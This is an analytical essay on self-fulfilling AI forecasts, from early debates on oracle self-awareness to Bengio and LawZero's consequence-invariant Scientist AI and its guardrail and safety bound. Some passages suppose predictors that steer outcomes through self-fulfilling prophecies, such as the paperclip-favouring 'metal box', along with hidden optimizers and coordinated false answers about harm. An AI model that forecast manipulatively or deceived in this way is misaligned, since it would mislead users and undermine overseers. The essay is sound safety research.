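The stapler comparison is still persuasive, although evhub seems to be right about where the duplicated information sits. Alder could predict what Alder will announce about a bank by running the routine it uses for banks. It could use the same routine to predict a rival forecaster with the same data. Sharing the routine makes its model of Alder very accurate without identifying Alder as the system that is running. It also doesn't mean that the network compares possible announcements by their consequences, which steering would require. The argument also depends on how strongly training favors simplicity,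 and neither side had a measurement of this. How much current models know about themselves is a separate, empirical question.

Two years later, a commenter on Byrnes's *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* (2021) raised simplicity again, arguing that training might produce a deceptive network even if nothing rewarded deception, because such a network could be the simplest one that does the task. Byrnes answered that a network unable to plan in the real world should be simpler still and would predict hidden text equally well. The commenter replied that planning may require nothing beyond the abilities that prediction already needs, such as building models and searching over strategies. Byrnes disagreed but was not very certain.

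### Self-consistent answers without self-location

Maxwell offered $100 to the first commenter who could explain crisply how a dualist predictor might go wrong, and later described several ways in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness* (2019). The predictor can start to go wrong when it holds a third-person belief that some forecaster's predictions always come true, though nobody is sure how the forecaster works. That forecaster could be the predictor itself, described in a way it doesn't recognize, or a different system.

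A predictor might draft a story about the future and revise it until it is consistent. In the first draft, Alder announces 0.25 for the ballot measure. Supporters respond, which raises the chance to 0.30 and makes Alder's forecast wrong. That is inconsistent with Alder's record, so the predictor changes the announcement to 0.30 and keeps revising until the announcement and the chance are both 1/3. The predictor would revise the story the same way whether or not it is Alder.

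Maxwell explained this with two predictors, A and B. A's input includes the facts that B is extremely accurate and that an important person is about to ask B for a forecast and act on it. Stories in which B gives no forecast or a wrong one are implausible, which leaves stories in which B's forecast comes true after the person has acted on it. While writing this explanation, Maxwell began to doubt that A would always find such a story. Changing B's forecast to match events may make the events a less believable response to the forecast, so a search that makes small edits could get stuck. Still, a self-consistent story is among the most plausible, and a good search will tend to find it. A search that starts with a million stories, one for each forecast B might give, would find one just by dropping those in which the forecast is wrong.

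This reasoning is sound for the ballot measure, since anyone who knows that B is always right and that voters react to B should conclude that B will announce 1/3. The bank example from the previous section is more troubling because 0.4 and 0.95 are both self-consistent. A search for the single most probable story tends to select one in which the bank fails. After B announces 0.95, the bank fails with probability 0.95, but after B announces 0.4, the more likely outcome is survival, with a probability of only 0.6. The search will therefore select the story with the bank run unless B is more than about one and a half times as likely to announce 0.4 as 0.95. This is the same bias towards predictable futures, but it occurs even without a scoring rule or a predictor that knows its own influence.

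Averaging doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose the predictor assigns equal probability to B announcing either figure and reports the overall risk, which is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.675. If the predictor is B, reporting this figure starts the run, because it is above 0.5.

Maxwell's second route is a seemingly endless recursion that may in fact end. A predictor that underestimates its computing power might simulate a weaker copy of itself, which simulates a still weaker copy, and so on until the innermost copy crashes. The copy simulating it then forecasts as if the predictor had announced nothing, which gives 0.25 for the ballot measure. The next copy out forecasts as if the predictor had announced 0.25, and the forecasts climb towards 1/3 with each further layer. The real predictor announces the outermost layer's forecast, which is nearly self-consistent even though no layer searched for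 a self-consistent answer.

Maxwell's claim that each layer comes one step closer to a fixed point is true of the ballot measure, but not in general. In the intensive care unit, the layers alternate between 90 and 20 percent, so the announced risk depends on whether the number of layers is odd or even. For the bank, the first layer gives 0.4, assuming that silence doesn't cause a run, and every later layer repeats it. The same bank can therefore survive under nested simulation and fail under story revision because of a detail of the inference method that its developers may never have thought about.

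The third route needs only persistent operators. They ask a question, see the answer change once people have reacted to it, and ask again to find out what is wrong. Each time, the predictor treats its last answer as a fact about the world, and eventually the answers stop changing. Two predictors with no model of themselves could do this by reading each other's forecasts. This is easy to imagine, since several AI companies already publish forecasts of the same political events. Maxwell saw one safeguard for the case Demski had raised, in which a predictor jumps straight to the end of the sequence. If its forecast were detailed enough, people could see the sequence in it and avoid a result they didn't want.

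None of these routes requires self-location, but they do require particular methods of inference. Maxwell's suggested remedies include using better methods and asking for forecasts made on the assumption that everyone will ignore them.

### The metal box

Maxwell awarded the prize to a commenter called Bunthut. Bunthut gives the predictor a crude description of itself and works out what follows.

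The predictor's world model contains a metal box on your desk, which is in fact the predictor. According to the model, the box always makes whichever self-fulfilling prophecy leads to the most paperclips. You ask how likely your digital records are to survive for 100 years. Suppose there are two self-consistent answers. If you hear 0.9, you decide digital storage is worth the trouble, and your careful backups give the records a 90 percent chance. If you hear 0.2, you stop trusting digital storage and print everything, and the neglected files have a 20 percent chance.

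The records' survival depends on your effort, which depends on what the box shows you, so the predictor has to predict the box's output. According to the description of the box, either 0.2 or 0.9 would be accurate if the box output it. Because people who print their records buy more paperclips, the predictor concludes that the box will output 0.2. You will then neglect your files, which will have a 20 percent chance of surviving, so the predictor correctly reports 0.2.

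The predictor has no preference for paperclips and never identifies the box as itself, yet it gives exactly the answer that a paperclip maximizer would choose if limited to self-consistent answers. It compares outcomes only to work out what the box would do. Maxwell's point about time travel doesn't help, because the crude description lets the predictor know the box's answer without first computing its own. As Bunthut puts it, "by believing it is simple, it becomes simple", meaning that the description may have been false at first, but the predictor makes it true by acting on it.

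As with the bank, the predictor's record would not reveal the problem, and each forecast would be further evidence that the box favors paper. If its world model instead described the box as picking whichever self-fulfilling answer is best for the user, the predictor would output 0.9, and its record would confirm that description equally well. When several answers are self-consistent, the predictor's beliefs about how it chooses among them can confirm themselves, and accurate forecasts give it little reason to revise those beliefs.

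Bunthut doesn't explain how the paperclip description would get into the model, and Byrnes's remark about errors that come out of nowhere applies here. But the description could come from the training text, since one of Byrnes's commenters pointed out that these systems read everything people write about them, including a good deal about oracles that manipulate their users. A few early forecasts that turned out badly by chance could also teach the predictor that the box makes harmful prophecies, as Maxwell had suggested in the original post. The case shows that the harm is possible, but not how likely it is. It also requires a question with more than one self-consistent answer. The ballot measure has only one, so the box would have to say 1/3 whatever goal the predictor attributed to it.

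### From self-knowledge to reasons for acting

Byrnes soon gave up on self-unawareness. *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*, published 16 days after the oracle post to supersede it, calls the separation "entirely unnecessary". Cutting off a system's information about itself might make its world model worse, since it is useful to know how one came to believe something. Byrnes also now thought an oracle could be safe with self-knowledge if its developers fixed the training data in advance and froze the model after training. A later note on the post says Byrnes is no longer excited about this direction either, because the most capable AI will probably need reinforcement learning.

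A commenter on the oracle post had already questioned whether self-knowledge was the right thing to worry about. The commenter argued that putting the sentence "I am running on this specific computer" into a system's memory would not make it an agent. In their view, a system is an agent if its world model has an open slot for its possible actions and it fills that slot according to the predicted results, whether or not it knows which computer it runs on.

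By 2021, Byrnes had reached a similar position. *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* calls the oracle post bad and says its first and biggest mistake was using the term "self-awareness". Byrnes now asked why each step of a computation happens. Byrnes calls processing within-universe if no step is made more likely by its anticipated effects outside the algorithm. If any step is made more likely by such effects, the processing is "4th-wall-breaking", as when an actor addresses the audience.

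Byrnes illustrates the difference with a mirror. A network learns by predicting the next frame of a video, and its own internal activity is added to what it must predict. It will learn some simple patterns in that activity and keep failing to predict the rest. As long as it only predicts, its processing stays within the universe of the algorithm, even though it is modeling itself. It breaks the fourth wall if it starts to adjust its activity to make the next frame easier to predict.

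The metal box is hard to classify by this test. The predictor outputs 0.2 because doing so leads to more paperclips, which looks like breaking the wall. But paperclips affect the output only because the predictor predicts that a certain machine will pursue them, and forecasting what a machine will do is ordinary prediction.

Byrnes didn't rule out that a predictor could come to see itself as part of the world it models. Some people suspect that they live in a simulation and occasionally try to influence whoever is running it. If they are right, they have begun to reason about the world outside the simulation without any prompting. Byrnes guessed that this would be harder for a network that only predicts hidden data. Such a network could predict what security researchers will discover, or watch itself in a mirror, while still "trying to understand the universe from outside it". Byrnes admitted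 that this argument was not rigorous. It relies on how the network is trained, since considering how its processing affects the world doesn't help it guess data that are already fixed.

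## The view that a predictor can know its own effects if training ignores them

By 2021, Byrnes was trying to make predictors safe through their training process rather than through the lack of a self-concept. Bengio and colleagues have since built a full design around the same idea. Their predictor can know that it exists, who reads its answers and what those readers will do, as long as its training is consequence-invariant. This means that no training signal rewards or selects the predictor for what happens after people receive its answers.

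The design develops the "Scientist AI" that Bengio and others proposed in 2025 in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. Scientist AI would have a world model that generates theories to explain data and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. They hoped that it could speed up research and guard against riskier systems without having goals of its own.

*The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded to build the system, illustrates the danger with a footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup and wants to forecast Brazil's result accurately. The player can predict a defeat and then throw the game to make the forecast correct. The new design is meant to produce a predictor that can forecast what would happen if the player did this, but has never been rewarded in training for doing anything similar.

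### Learning from claims without imitating them

The predictor, written Q, takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. Before training, a process called contextualization sorts the data. Direct measurements, the outputs of executed code and proven results count as facts, and everything else becomes a record that somebody said something. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of a company that calls its product safe. The training data would record only that the company said so on a certain date.

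Whether the product really is safe becomes a hidden variable, which Q learns to estimate because it helps explain what the company, its customers and its regulators said. An ordinary language model instead learns to continue text as the writers would have, and Bengio and colleagues think this can teach it the writers' drives as well as their knowledge.

Training aims to make Q's answers match a Bayesian posterior, which comes from conditioning a prior on a fixed set of records. The prior spreads belief over a vast range of causal models, which are programs that specify how variables depend on one another, and it favors models with short descriptions. The training loss measures how far Q's answers are from the posterior, and it reaches zero only if they match on every question. Nobody can compute the posterior exactly, so a real Q would only approximate it. A second learned component, the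 Explainer, helps by proposing intermediate statements for Q to assess.

### Adding the predictor's answers to the world model

A world model that covers everything Q might affect needs variables for Q's own answers. This looks circular, because people can ask Q about an answer, and the reply needs its own variable too. Bengio and colleagues avoid this by adding statements in levels. The bottom level contains ordinary statements, such as "the bank fails in March". The next level adds statements about the numbers Q gives in answer to questions about the bottom level. Questions can then mention those numbers, and a further level describes Q's answers to those questions. Each statement about an answer refers only to lower levels, so none of the definitions is circular.

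The number that the public sees may differ from Q's estimate, because a scaffold, ordinary code around Q, decides whether to release an answer and which one. The world model treats this release as a future event. Bengio and colleagues define the past as the training records and anything that could have caused them. They exclude every causal model in which the current predictor's answers influence its own training data. If people later record the effects of the answers, those records can enter the data only for another training run, which raises a separate question about feedback between runs.

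Q must also answer questions about interventions. An intervention, written do(answer = 0.95), sets the answer from outside, as the reaction function does, so the answer carries no information about its causes. In training, developers would tell Q, in Fornasiere and colleagues' wording, "I know you may give a different answer", and then ask how likely the event would be if it were to output q, for many values of q.

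For the ballot measure, whose reaction function was g(p) = 0.2 + 0.4p, the correct replies are 0.2 for do(answer = 0), 1/3 for do(answer = 1/3) and 0.6 for do(answer = 1). If the scaffold releases nothing, the correct reply is 0.25. So Q has to learn the whole reaction function. A predictor that searched for the best score would announce 0 to make defeat more certain. Training doesn't reward Q for this, because it compares Q's reply under each intervention with the posterior, and that comparison doesn't depend on which figure the scaffold later releases.

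Training adjusts a network by tracing its errors back to the weights that produced them. Another rule applies when Q works through a chain of events that includes one of its own released answers. No correction may pass back through that answer into Q, because otherwise training could make a later forecast more accurate by changing the earlier answer that shaped events.

Under these rules, each question has one correct answer, because the posterior is the prior conditioned on data that are already fixed. This holds even for the bank with two self-consistent answers, because "how likely is failure if the answer is 0.4?" and "how likely is failure if the answer is 0.95?" are different questions. The mathematics is not quite finished, because Bengio and colleagues leave adding the do-notation to the formal language for later work.

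Interventions also deal with Bunthut's metal box, where the predictor reported 0.2 because it believed the box would choose 0.2. Under do(answer = 0.2) or do(answer = 0.9), the figure is set from outside, so beliefs about how the box chooses make no difference. Those beliefs matter again when someone asks the question without an intervention, because Q then has to average over the figures the scaffold might release.

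Q could still get the reaction function wrong. Fornasiere and colleagues call evaluating such questions accurately an open problem. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a blog post about the 2025 proposal, argues that passive data can't solve it, because several causal models can fit the same correlations and only assumptions or experiments can tell them apart. A commenter replied that useful assumptions are easy to find, since causes generally come before effects and people usually use causal language correctly. The blogger thought this would produce an index of human knowledge rather than a scientist.

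An archive of human experiments contains many interventions that other people made, which weakens the objection. Bengio and colleagues also suggest setting up toy cases in which forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the data. They require future events to follow mechanisms already at work in the past, so Q could use depositors' reactions to rumors and credit ratings, for example, to help predict their reactions to its own figures. Q's estimates would probably be least reliable if people came to trust it more than they had trusted any forecaster in the archive.

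### The scaffold has to choose

The scaffold still has to decide which number to publish. Bengio and colleagues want it to find a figure that satisfies

q = Q(y | x, do(answer = q)),

where y is the statement and x is the context. This is the condition for a self-consistent answer, with Q's estimates in place of the true reaction function. It has one solution for the ballot measure, two for the bank and none for Hudson's intensive care unit.

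So there is still a choice among futures, but the scaffold makes it rather than Q. Bengio and colleagues require explicit, audited criteria for making it. These can include how closely a candidate satisfies the equation, how well calibrated Q is on the fixed data and how much harm Q predicts each candidate would cause. Heitzig objects that this leaves the choice to human judgement rather than to a fixed rule.

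The scaffold's criterion can matter a great deal. If its designers list bank failures as a harm, it can release 0.4 rather than 0.95. If they didn't think of banks, it needs some other rule, because Q doesn't contain the missing value judgement. LawZero acknowledges that its training doesn't make the predictor morally good, though it also doesn't make it sycophantic or scheming.

Fornasiere and colleagues suggest a rule that ignores consequences, under which the predictor picks the answer that commits it to the least about the future. If this means the answer that leaves the most uncertainty, the rule gives 0.4 for this bank. But for the sounder bank, which had only a 2 percent chance of failing without a run, a forecast of 0.95 leaves more uncertainty than one of 0.02. A predictor following the rule would therefore publish 0.95 and start a run on the sounder bank.

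When no forecast satisfies the equation, the scaffold can release the one that comes closest. In the intensive care unit, a forecast of 0.7 doesn't trigger the extra care, so the risk is 0.9 and the forecast is off by 0.2. Any higher forecast triggers the care, which lowers the risk to 0.2, so the forecast is off by at least 0.5. The scaffold would therefore release 0.7 and the patient would go without the care, just as with the predictor that searched for the best score. But an auditor can find the fault in the new design, because it lies in a written rule rather than in a network's weights.

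The paper also gives inconsistent definitions of the figure the scaffold releases. In one, the figure is at least approximately a solution to the equation, and in another it is Q's plain estimate. For the bank, a plain estimate could be the average of 0.675 that starts the run.

The scaffold can also withhold an answer, using a check called the guardrail. It uses Q to estimate the probability p of a designated harm with and without releasing the answer. If releasing the answer would raise the log-odds of the harm, log(p/(1 − p)), by at least a set threshold, the scaffold withholds it.

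In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. Q estimates a 55 percent chance that they would, but also a 30 percent chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the scaffold returns no prediction. If the chance of harm without an answer were, say, 1 percent, releasing the figure would raise the log-odds of harm by about 3.7.

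The guardrail is based on the assumption that saying nothing is the cautious option, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. If the intensive care unit gave no extra care without a forecast, the guardrail would not help the patient, because publishing 0.7 would do no more harm than publishing nothing.

### What consequence-invariance rules out

Consequence-invariance restricts how developers select versions of Q as well as how they reward it. They may not compare several versions after release and keep the one with the most accurate forecasts, because a version could score well by making events more predictable. They may train Q to forecast consequences, and the scaffold may act on those forecasts, but no forecast or observation of the effects of Q's answers may influence which version they select.

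Bengio and colleagues also define consequence invariance formally, as a symmetry. Future events can be relabeled in a way that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, for example by swapping heads and tails in every future coin toss. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats every predictor and its relabeled counterpart alike. A process that rewarded predictors for bringing about heads would fail this test, because the counterpart of a successful predictor would bring about tails and get no reward.

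They illustrate the definition with a number that goes up or down by one at each step. The chance that it goes up equals the probability the predictor announces, as long as that is between 1/4 and 3/4. Every announcement in that range is self-consistent, so a predictor could steer the number without being inaccurate. To bring it to 10, for instance, the predictor could announce 3/4 whenever the number was below 10 and 1/4 whenever it was above.

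But swapping positive and negative numbers leaves this world unchanged, provided the prior treats all possible announcements as equally likely. A predictor that respects this symmetry must pull towards −10 exactly as much as towards 10, so it can't follow the policy that leads to 10 from every starting point. It can still pull the number towards zero, as Bengio and colleagues point out, because the swap leaves that policy unchanged too.

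The formal definition therefore offers less protection where the world has fewer symmetries. For example, a bank's failure and its survival usually have different prior probabilities, so no permitted relabeling simply swaps them. Bengio and colleagues call the dependence on symmetries a critical caveat but do not analyze it. They also acknowledge that the property is hard to test from a system's behavior, and that the exact relationship between the formal definition and the ban on rewarding consequences needs more work.

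### The safety bound

Even if the posterior is safe, training might produce a dangerous predictor before reaching it. The paper's main theorem bounds the probability of this. Designers specify a harmful event, such as the system escaping human oversight. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of that event by more than a chosen limit, compared with never answering. Bengio and colleagues then sort all possible predictors into bands by training loss, so those in the same band are about equally far from the posterior overall.

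The bound has two factors. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band at the start of training, when the network's weights are still random. C_bad is an upper limit on how many times training can multiply the dangerous share within a band. At every step of training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

As an invented example, suppose there are three bands, and the dangerous share starts at 1 in a billion in the high-loss band, 2 in a billion in the middle band and 5 in a billion in the low-loss band. R_shell is then 5 in a billion. If training never multiplies any of these shares by more than 1,000, C_bad is 1,000 and the bound is 5 in a million.

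To see why the bound holds, take a point in training at which the predictor has a 10 percent chance of being in the high-loss band, a 30 percent chance of being in the middle band and a 60 percent chance of being in the low-loss band. The probability that it is dangerous is at most

1,000 × (0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.6 × 5) = 3,700 in a billion,

or 3.7 in a million. This is an average over the bands, so it can't exceed the figure for the worst band, which is 5 in a million. The general proof works the same way.

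The proof is correct, but it requires only that some finite C_bad exists, and in this example one always does. A C_bad of one billion is always large enough, because multiplying any of the three starting shares by a billion gives at least 1, and no share can be greater than 1. The bound is then 5, which is useless as a limit on a probability. The result is informative only if C_bad is small. Consequence-invariance is a reason to expect that, but the theorem does not assume it.

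Bengio and colleagues prove the bound and show that the exact posterior is consequence-invariant. They acknowledge that they only argue that R_shell and C_bad are small, and that they assume Q approaches the posterior with enough computation. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, describes it as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

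Bengio and colleagues argue that R_shell is small because serious harm takes many coordinated errors. Suppose Q checks the replies of a mental-health chatbot, and harming 100 users would require Q to wrongly approve 100 replies to each of them. If 1 percent of the predictors in a band made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10 to the power of −20,000. They offer this only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence.

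The independence assumption is hard to accept because a network's errors often have a common cause. Suppose a predictor wrongly treats text on a screen as having no effect on the people who read it. It then estimates the same risk of harm whether the scaffold releases a reply or withholds it, so the guardrail never blocks anything. This one mistake would produce all 10,000 errors without coordination or a hidden goal. John_Maxwell's dualist could make a similar mistake about its own forecasts.

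Bengio and colleagues require training to give weight to questions about harm, so a mistake like this would raise the loss. But R_shell covers every band, including high-loss ones, and Bengio and colleagues have not measured how common such mistakes are. They also acknowledge that dangerous predictors could be much less rare if harmful errors lined up with changes that barely affect the loss.

They argue that C_bad is small because training never receives a signal that marks a predictor as dangerous. Training could concentrate on dangerous predictors only if danger happened to correlate with something that does guide training, such as gradients, which show how changing each weight would affect the loss. They propose testing whether these features can distinguish predictors that are dangerous by some proxy measure from others with the same loss. Researchers could also search a band for dangerous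 predictors. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not confirm it.

Bengio and colleagues offer a simpler result for readers who doubt that C_bad is small. With enough computation, Q approaches the posterior, and the guarded system becomes as safe as the posterior would be behind the same guardrail. For the system to be safe, the guarded posterior must still be safe over a whole deployment, which checking answers one at a time does not ensure.

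Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the guardrail's threshold is 0.02 and each answer adds 0.01 to the log-odds of a disaster that starts with a probability of one in a million. Every answer passes the check, but if the increases add up, 1,000 answers raise the log-odds by 10 and the probability to about 2 percent.

### Other ways for goals to get in

A predictor could acquire goals even if training never rewarded it for consequences. *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* argues that the model that best predicts the data is likely to be a consequentialist, a system that chooses its outputs for their results, because such systems are more general than collections of rules of thumb. A reader objected that developers normally fit a model to past observations and extrapolate from it, rather than giving a prediction task to an advanced agent. But fitting a model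 to past observations could still produce a consequentialist.

Bengio and colleagues reply that the bound counts every dangerous predictor, whatever makes it dangerous. A hidden optimizer would have to give coordinated false answers about harm, and they expect predictors that do so to be rare at any given level of loss. This reply depends on C_bad being small, which is the point in dispute. If goal-directed search helps a network predict, training will favor it for accuracy alone, and networks that contain it may be dangerous more often than others with the same loss. Training would then multiply the share of dangerous predictors without rewarding any predictor for the consequences of its predictions.

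Q's answers might also leave out some of what the network represents internally. AI safety researchers call this the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Wiblin, summarizing an interview with Bengio, presents the design as a way to address this, because people could ask in ordinary language whether a claim is true, rather than what some person would say. The Explainer must also state the intermediate claims behind a prediction. Q's probabilities for those claims affect the final prediction, so a plausible but irrelevant explanation would tend to make it less accurate.

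This helps only with beliefs that the system can put into words, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the problem is not fully solved. For other beliefs, they again rely on the bound. They think a hidden belief is dangerous only if it leads to a coordinated pattern of wrong answers about harm.

The prior and the data could also be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues call the posterior honest because it depends only on them and has no separate policy about what to report. But someone could choose the records, or design the prior, so that honest answers led users towards harm, and good training would reproduce that bias. Their argument doesn't cover deliberate manipulation, and they think such a bias is very unlikely to arise by accident.

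They also consider a posterior that explains its data by positing a malicious agent. They expect people to discover this by querying Q for its explanations, and they expect the guardrail to become stricter, because a predictor that infers a malicious agent will also predict harm from it. The second point is less convincing if the agent would do the same harm whether or not the scaffold answered, since the guardrail responds only to the difference in harm between those two cases.

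The design also needs a program for contextualization, which does not exist yet. Bengio and colleagues set out what the program must achieve but do not give a complete algorithm. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* points out that researchers have tried for decades to build a formal language that maps onto reality, and warns that training on human text could again produce a model that plays malicious characters.

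The first point is weaker against the 2026 design, which keeps statements in ordinary language and mostly has to record who said what. Bengio and colleagues reply to the second that the system would treat a record of a malicious remark as evidence to explain rather than text to imitate, and that they would not start Q from an existing language model. They would treat statements from most sources as claims by default and have the system withhold answers when the meaning of the data was uncertain.

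Because of this caution, the data would contain few confirmed facts outside mathematics and science, so Q would get little direct practice at judging what is true in areas such as politics. Bengio and colleagues therefore require the Explainer to include the truth of each claim among the possible reasons someone made it. They hope this will generalize, but treat that as an assumption developers must test.

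### Agency in the scaffold

Even a disinterested Q could be part of a system that pursues outcomes. In Lu and Bengio's version, the scaffold receives a goal, makes a plan and proposes actions, such as installing a software patch. Q estimates how likely the patch is to fix the flaw, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness. The system then compares these estimates with thresholds that people set in advance.

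Bengio and colleagues argue that this puts the system's goals in code that people can inspect. But they also let the scaffold call an untrusted AI agent, whose goals may not be written down. Safety then depends on whether Q detects a harmful plan.

People could also create an agent by following Q's advice. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* gives the example of asking how to cure cancer and getting a list of steps that includes building an AI agent to do it. The guardrail might block such an answer, but only if Q predicted that it would lead to a harm the designers had specified.

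Bengio and colleagues exclude agentic systems built on Q from their safety case, and LawZero describes such systems as a subject of current research. Lu and Bengio would combine Q with independent checks, limits on the agent's permissions and human approval for some decisions, so that safety would not depend on the predictor alone.

Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported in November 2026 that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, and that the system will first be used to block harmful actions by other companies' AI systems. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute R_shell or C_bad directly, so evidence about their size must come from experiments on trained predictors.

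## Does good prediction require a self-model, and how complete can it be?

Bengio and colleagues want their predictor to learn how people would react to every figure it might release. Most forecasts need much less self-knowledge. If nobody reacts to a forecast, a predictor loses nothing by leaving itself out of its world model. Even when people do react, the loss may be small, as it was for the ballot measure, but it was very large in Hudson's intensive care unit.

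So a forecaster of human affairs sometimes has to account for its own effects. Social scientists disagreed about whether that was possible long before anyone built an AI forecaster.

### The dispute over public predictions

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic theory and statistics could not forecast the economy. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) explain in *Performative Prediction*, he reasoned that a forecast published with enough authority changes what people do, and he thought this would necessarily make it wrong. For example, if a traffic service predicts that a road will be clear, drivers switch to it and it fills up.

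Karl Popper called the influence of a prediction on the predicted event the Oedipus effect, after the king who fulfilled a prophecy by trying to escape it. In a 1957 preface, which the blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes, he also claimed to have proved that no scientific predictor, "whether a human scientist or a calculating machine", can predict its own future results by scientific methods. This argument applies even if nobody hears the prediction. Popper concluded that nobody can predict the course of history, because it depends on what people will discover. He thought some social prediction was still possible, for example to test economic theories.

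Two papers answered Morgenstern in 1954: Herbert Simon's paper on election polls, mentioned earlier, and a study of prices by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which forecasters keep to themselves, from public ones. They accepted that publishing a prediction can change the outcome, but asked whether some public prediction would come true anyway.

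Their answer was yes, and the proof for a single probability is simple. The reaction function g can be plotted as a curve in a square, with the announced probability p along the bottom and the resulting probability g(p) up the side. Self-consistent answers are the points where the curve meets the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The curve must start on or above the diagonal, which is at 0 on the left edge, and end on or below it, because the diagonal is at 1 on the right edge. If g is continuous, the curve must therefore touch the diagonal somewhere. In symbols, g(0) − 0 ≥ 0 and g(1) − 1 ≤ 0, so g(p) − p = 0 for some p.

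The ballot measure's curve starts at 0.2, ends at 0.6 and crosses the diagonal at 1/3. For questions with more than two outcomes, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a result from topology, leads to the same conclusion.

The proof relies on the curve having no gaps. In the intensive care unit, the curve stays at 0.9 until the forecast reaches 0.7 and then drops to 0.2, so it never meets the diagonal. If the unit increased its care gradually, a correct public forecast would exist. Suppose the risk fell in a straight line from 0.9 at a forecast of 0.6 to 0.2 at a forecast of 0.8. Then a forecast of 2/3 would produce a risk of 2/3.

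The proof doesn't limit the curve to one crossing. A continuous curve that starts above the diagonal and ends below it can cross three or five times, for example. Heitzig's startup has three self-consistent answers, and the bank has only two because its curve jumps at 0.5. If depositors reacted a little more gradually around that point, the curve would cross the diagonal on its way up, adding a third answer near 0.5. That answer would be unstable, because raising the announced risk slightly would raise the actual risk by more.

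Oesterheld and colleagues give a condition that rules out multiple self-consistent answers. The slope of the reaction function must always stay below some number smaller than 1. Two self-consistent answers 0.3 apart, for example, would require the event's probability to move by the full 0.3 between them, but under this condition it moves by less. The ballot measure meets the condition because its slope is 0.4. So a forecaster with modest influence has only one self-consistent answer to find, but an influential one may have several.

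### Finding a correct public prediction

The 1954 papers proved that a correct public prediction exists but did not show how to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster would have to know the whole reaction function, including how far people will believe the forecast. The forecaster might never learn this. Knowing how far people will believe the forecast is also a kind of self-knowledge, because it concerns the forecaster's own authority.

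How much forecasters need to estimate their own credibility depends on the audience. Palacio-Vera's model contains "hermits", such as drivers choosing a road, who do the opposite of what they expect most others to do, and "trackers", such as depositors in a bank run, who do the same as others. People revise their expectations after each error. If enough of them are hermits, the group settles into a stable pattern, and a forecaster who can predict it privately can also predict it publicly without knowing how many people believe the forecast. In this model, then, someone forecasting traffic doesn't need to estimate their own credibility. If everyone is a tracker, a forecast can come true simply because people believe it, so credibility becomes the main obstacle and someone forecasting bank runs has to estimate it.

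The existence result has limits. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) extended the question from a single market to a model of a whole economy under uncertainty. It showed that a statistically correct public prediction could fail to exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the prediction used only a very narrow class of data.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that a forecaster can efficiently learn to make accurate public predictions, even when a tiny change in the forecast can abruptly change how people react. The method starts with an algorithm that forecasts cases one at a time and keeps its errors from building up even if an adversary picks the outcomes, so it also works when people react to the forecasts. The method then converts the algorithm's outputs into a single forecaster that chooses partly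 at random. The remaining error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so a hundred times as many cases make it about ten times smaller.

Perdomo's guarantee can hold even for the intensive care unit, which has no self-consistent forecast. Suppose the forecaster announces 0.700 for five patients in every seven and 0.701 for the other two. The five get no extra care and have a 90 percent risk of death, while the two get it and have a 20 percent risk. The average risk is (5 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.2)/7 = 0.7. Rounded to the nearest percent, every forecast is 70 percent, and 70 percent of the patients die. Yet every individual forecast is wrong, by 0.2 for the five and by about 0.5 for the two. The guarantee covers only a chosen set of statistical tests, and a test that distinguished 0.700 from 0.701 would expose the error.

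The forecaster in this method has no self-model. It needs only a record of its forecasts and what followed, and never has to work out why they differed. The ballot measure was similar, since a forecaster that simply corrected its last error would approach 1/3. So a predictor that sees enough similar cases, as one in a hospital would, doesn't always need to represent its own influence to predict well. A forecaster asked about a single bank or referendum lacks those cases and must work out in advance how people will react to its forecast.

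Accuracy of this kind can also be of very little use. Perdomo proves that a forecaster can pass every such test while explaining none of the variation in outcomes. As an extreme example, suppose that announcing a probability p makes the outcome occur with probability p, so that g(p) = p. A forecaster that announces 0.5 every time is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts don't distinguish one case from another. Its Brier loss is 0.25, the highest an accurate forecast can have, and announcing 0 or 1 would have reduced the loss to zero.

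### Why exact self-simulation never finishes

Popper's objection concerns what a predictor can know about itself, and its simplest version is correct. Suppose Alder, the forecasting system from the earlier examples, tries to find out what it will announce by running an exact copy of itself on the same question. That copy then runs its own copy, and so on, which is the regress John_Maxwell described.

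A program can contain its own complete source code, but Alder can't finish an exact simulation of itself in time to use the result in its answer. If Alder takes T steps to answer, simulating that process exactly takes at least T steps, and using the result takes at least one more. T would then have to be at least T + 1, which is impossible for any finite number. A faster computer would not help, because the simulation would still need as many steps.

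This rules out only one method of self-prediction, in which Alder fits its whole computation inside one part of that computation. Alder can still often predict its next answer from its past ones, as Demski suggested. It can also use general facts about its program, such as that it never outputs a probability above 0.99, or simulate a smaller version of itself.

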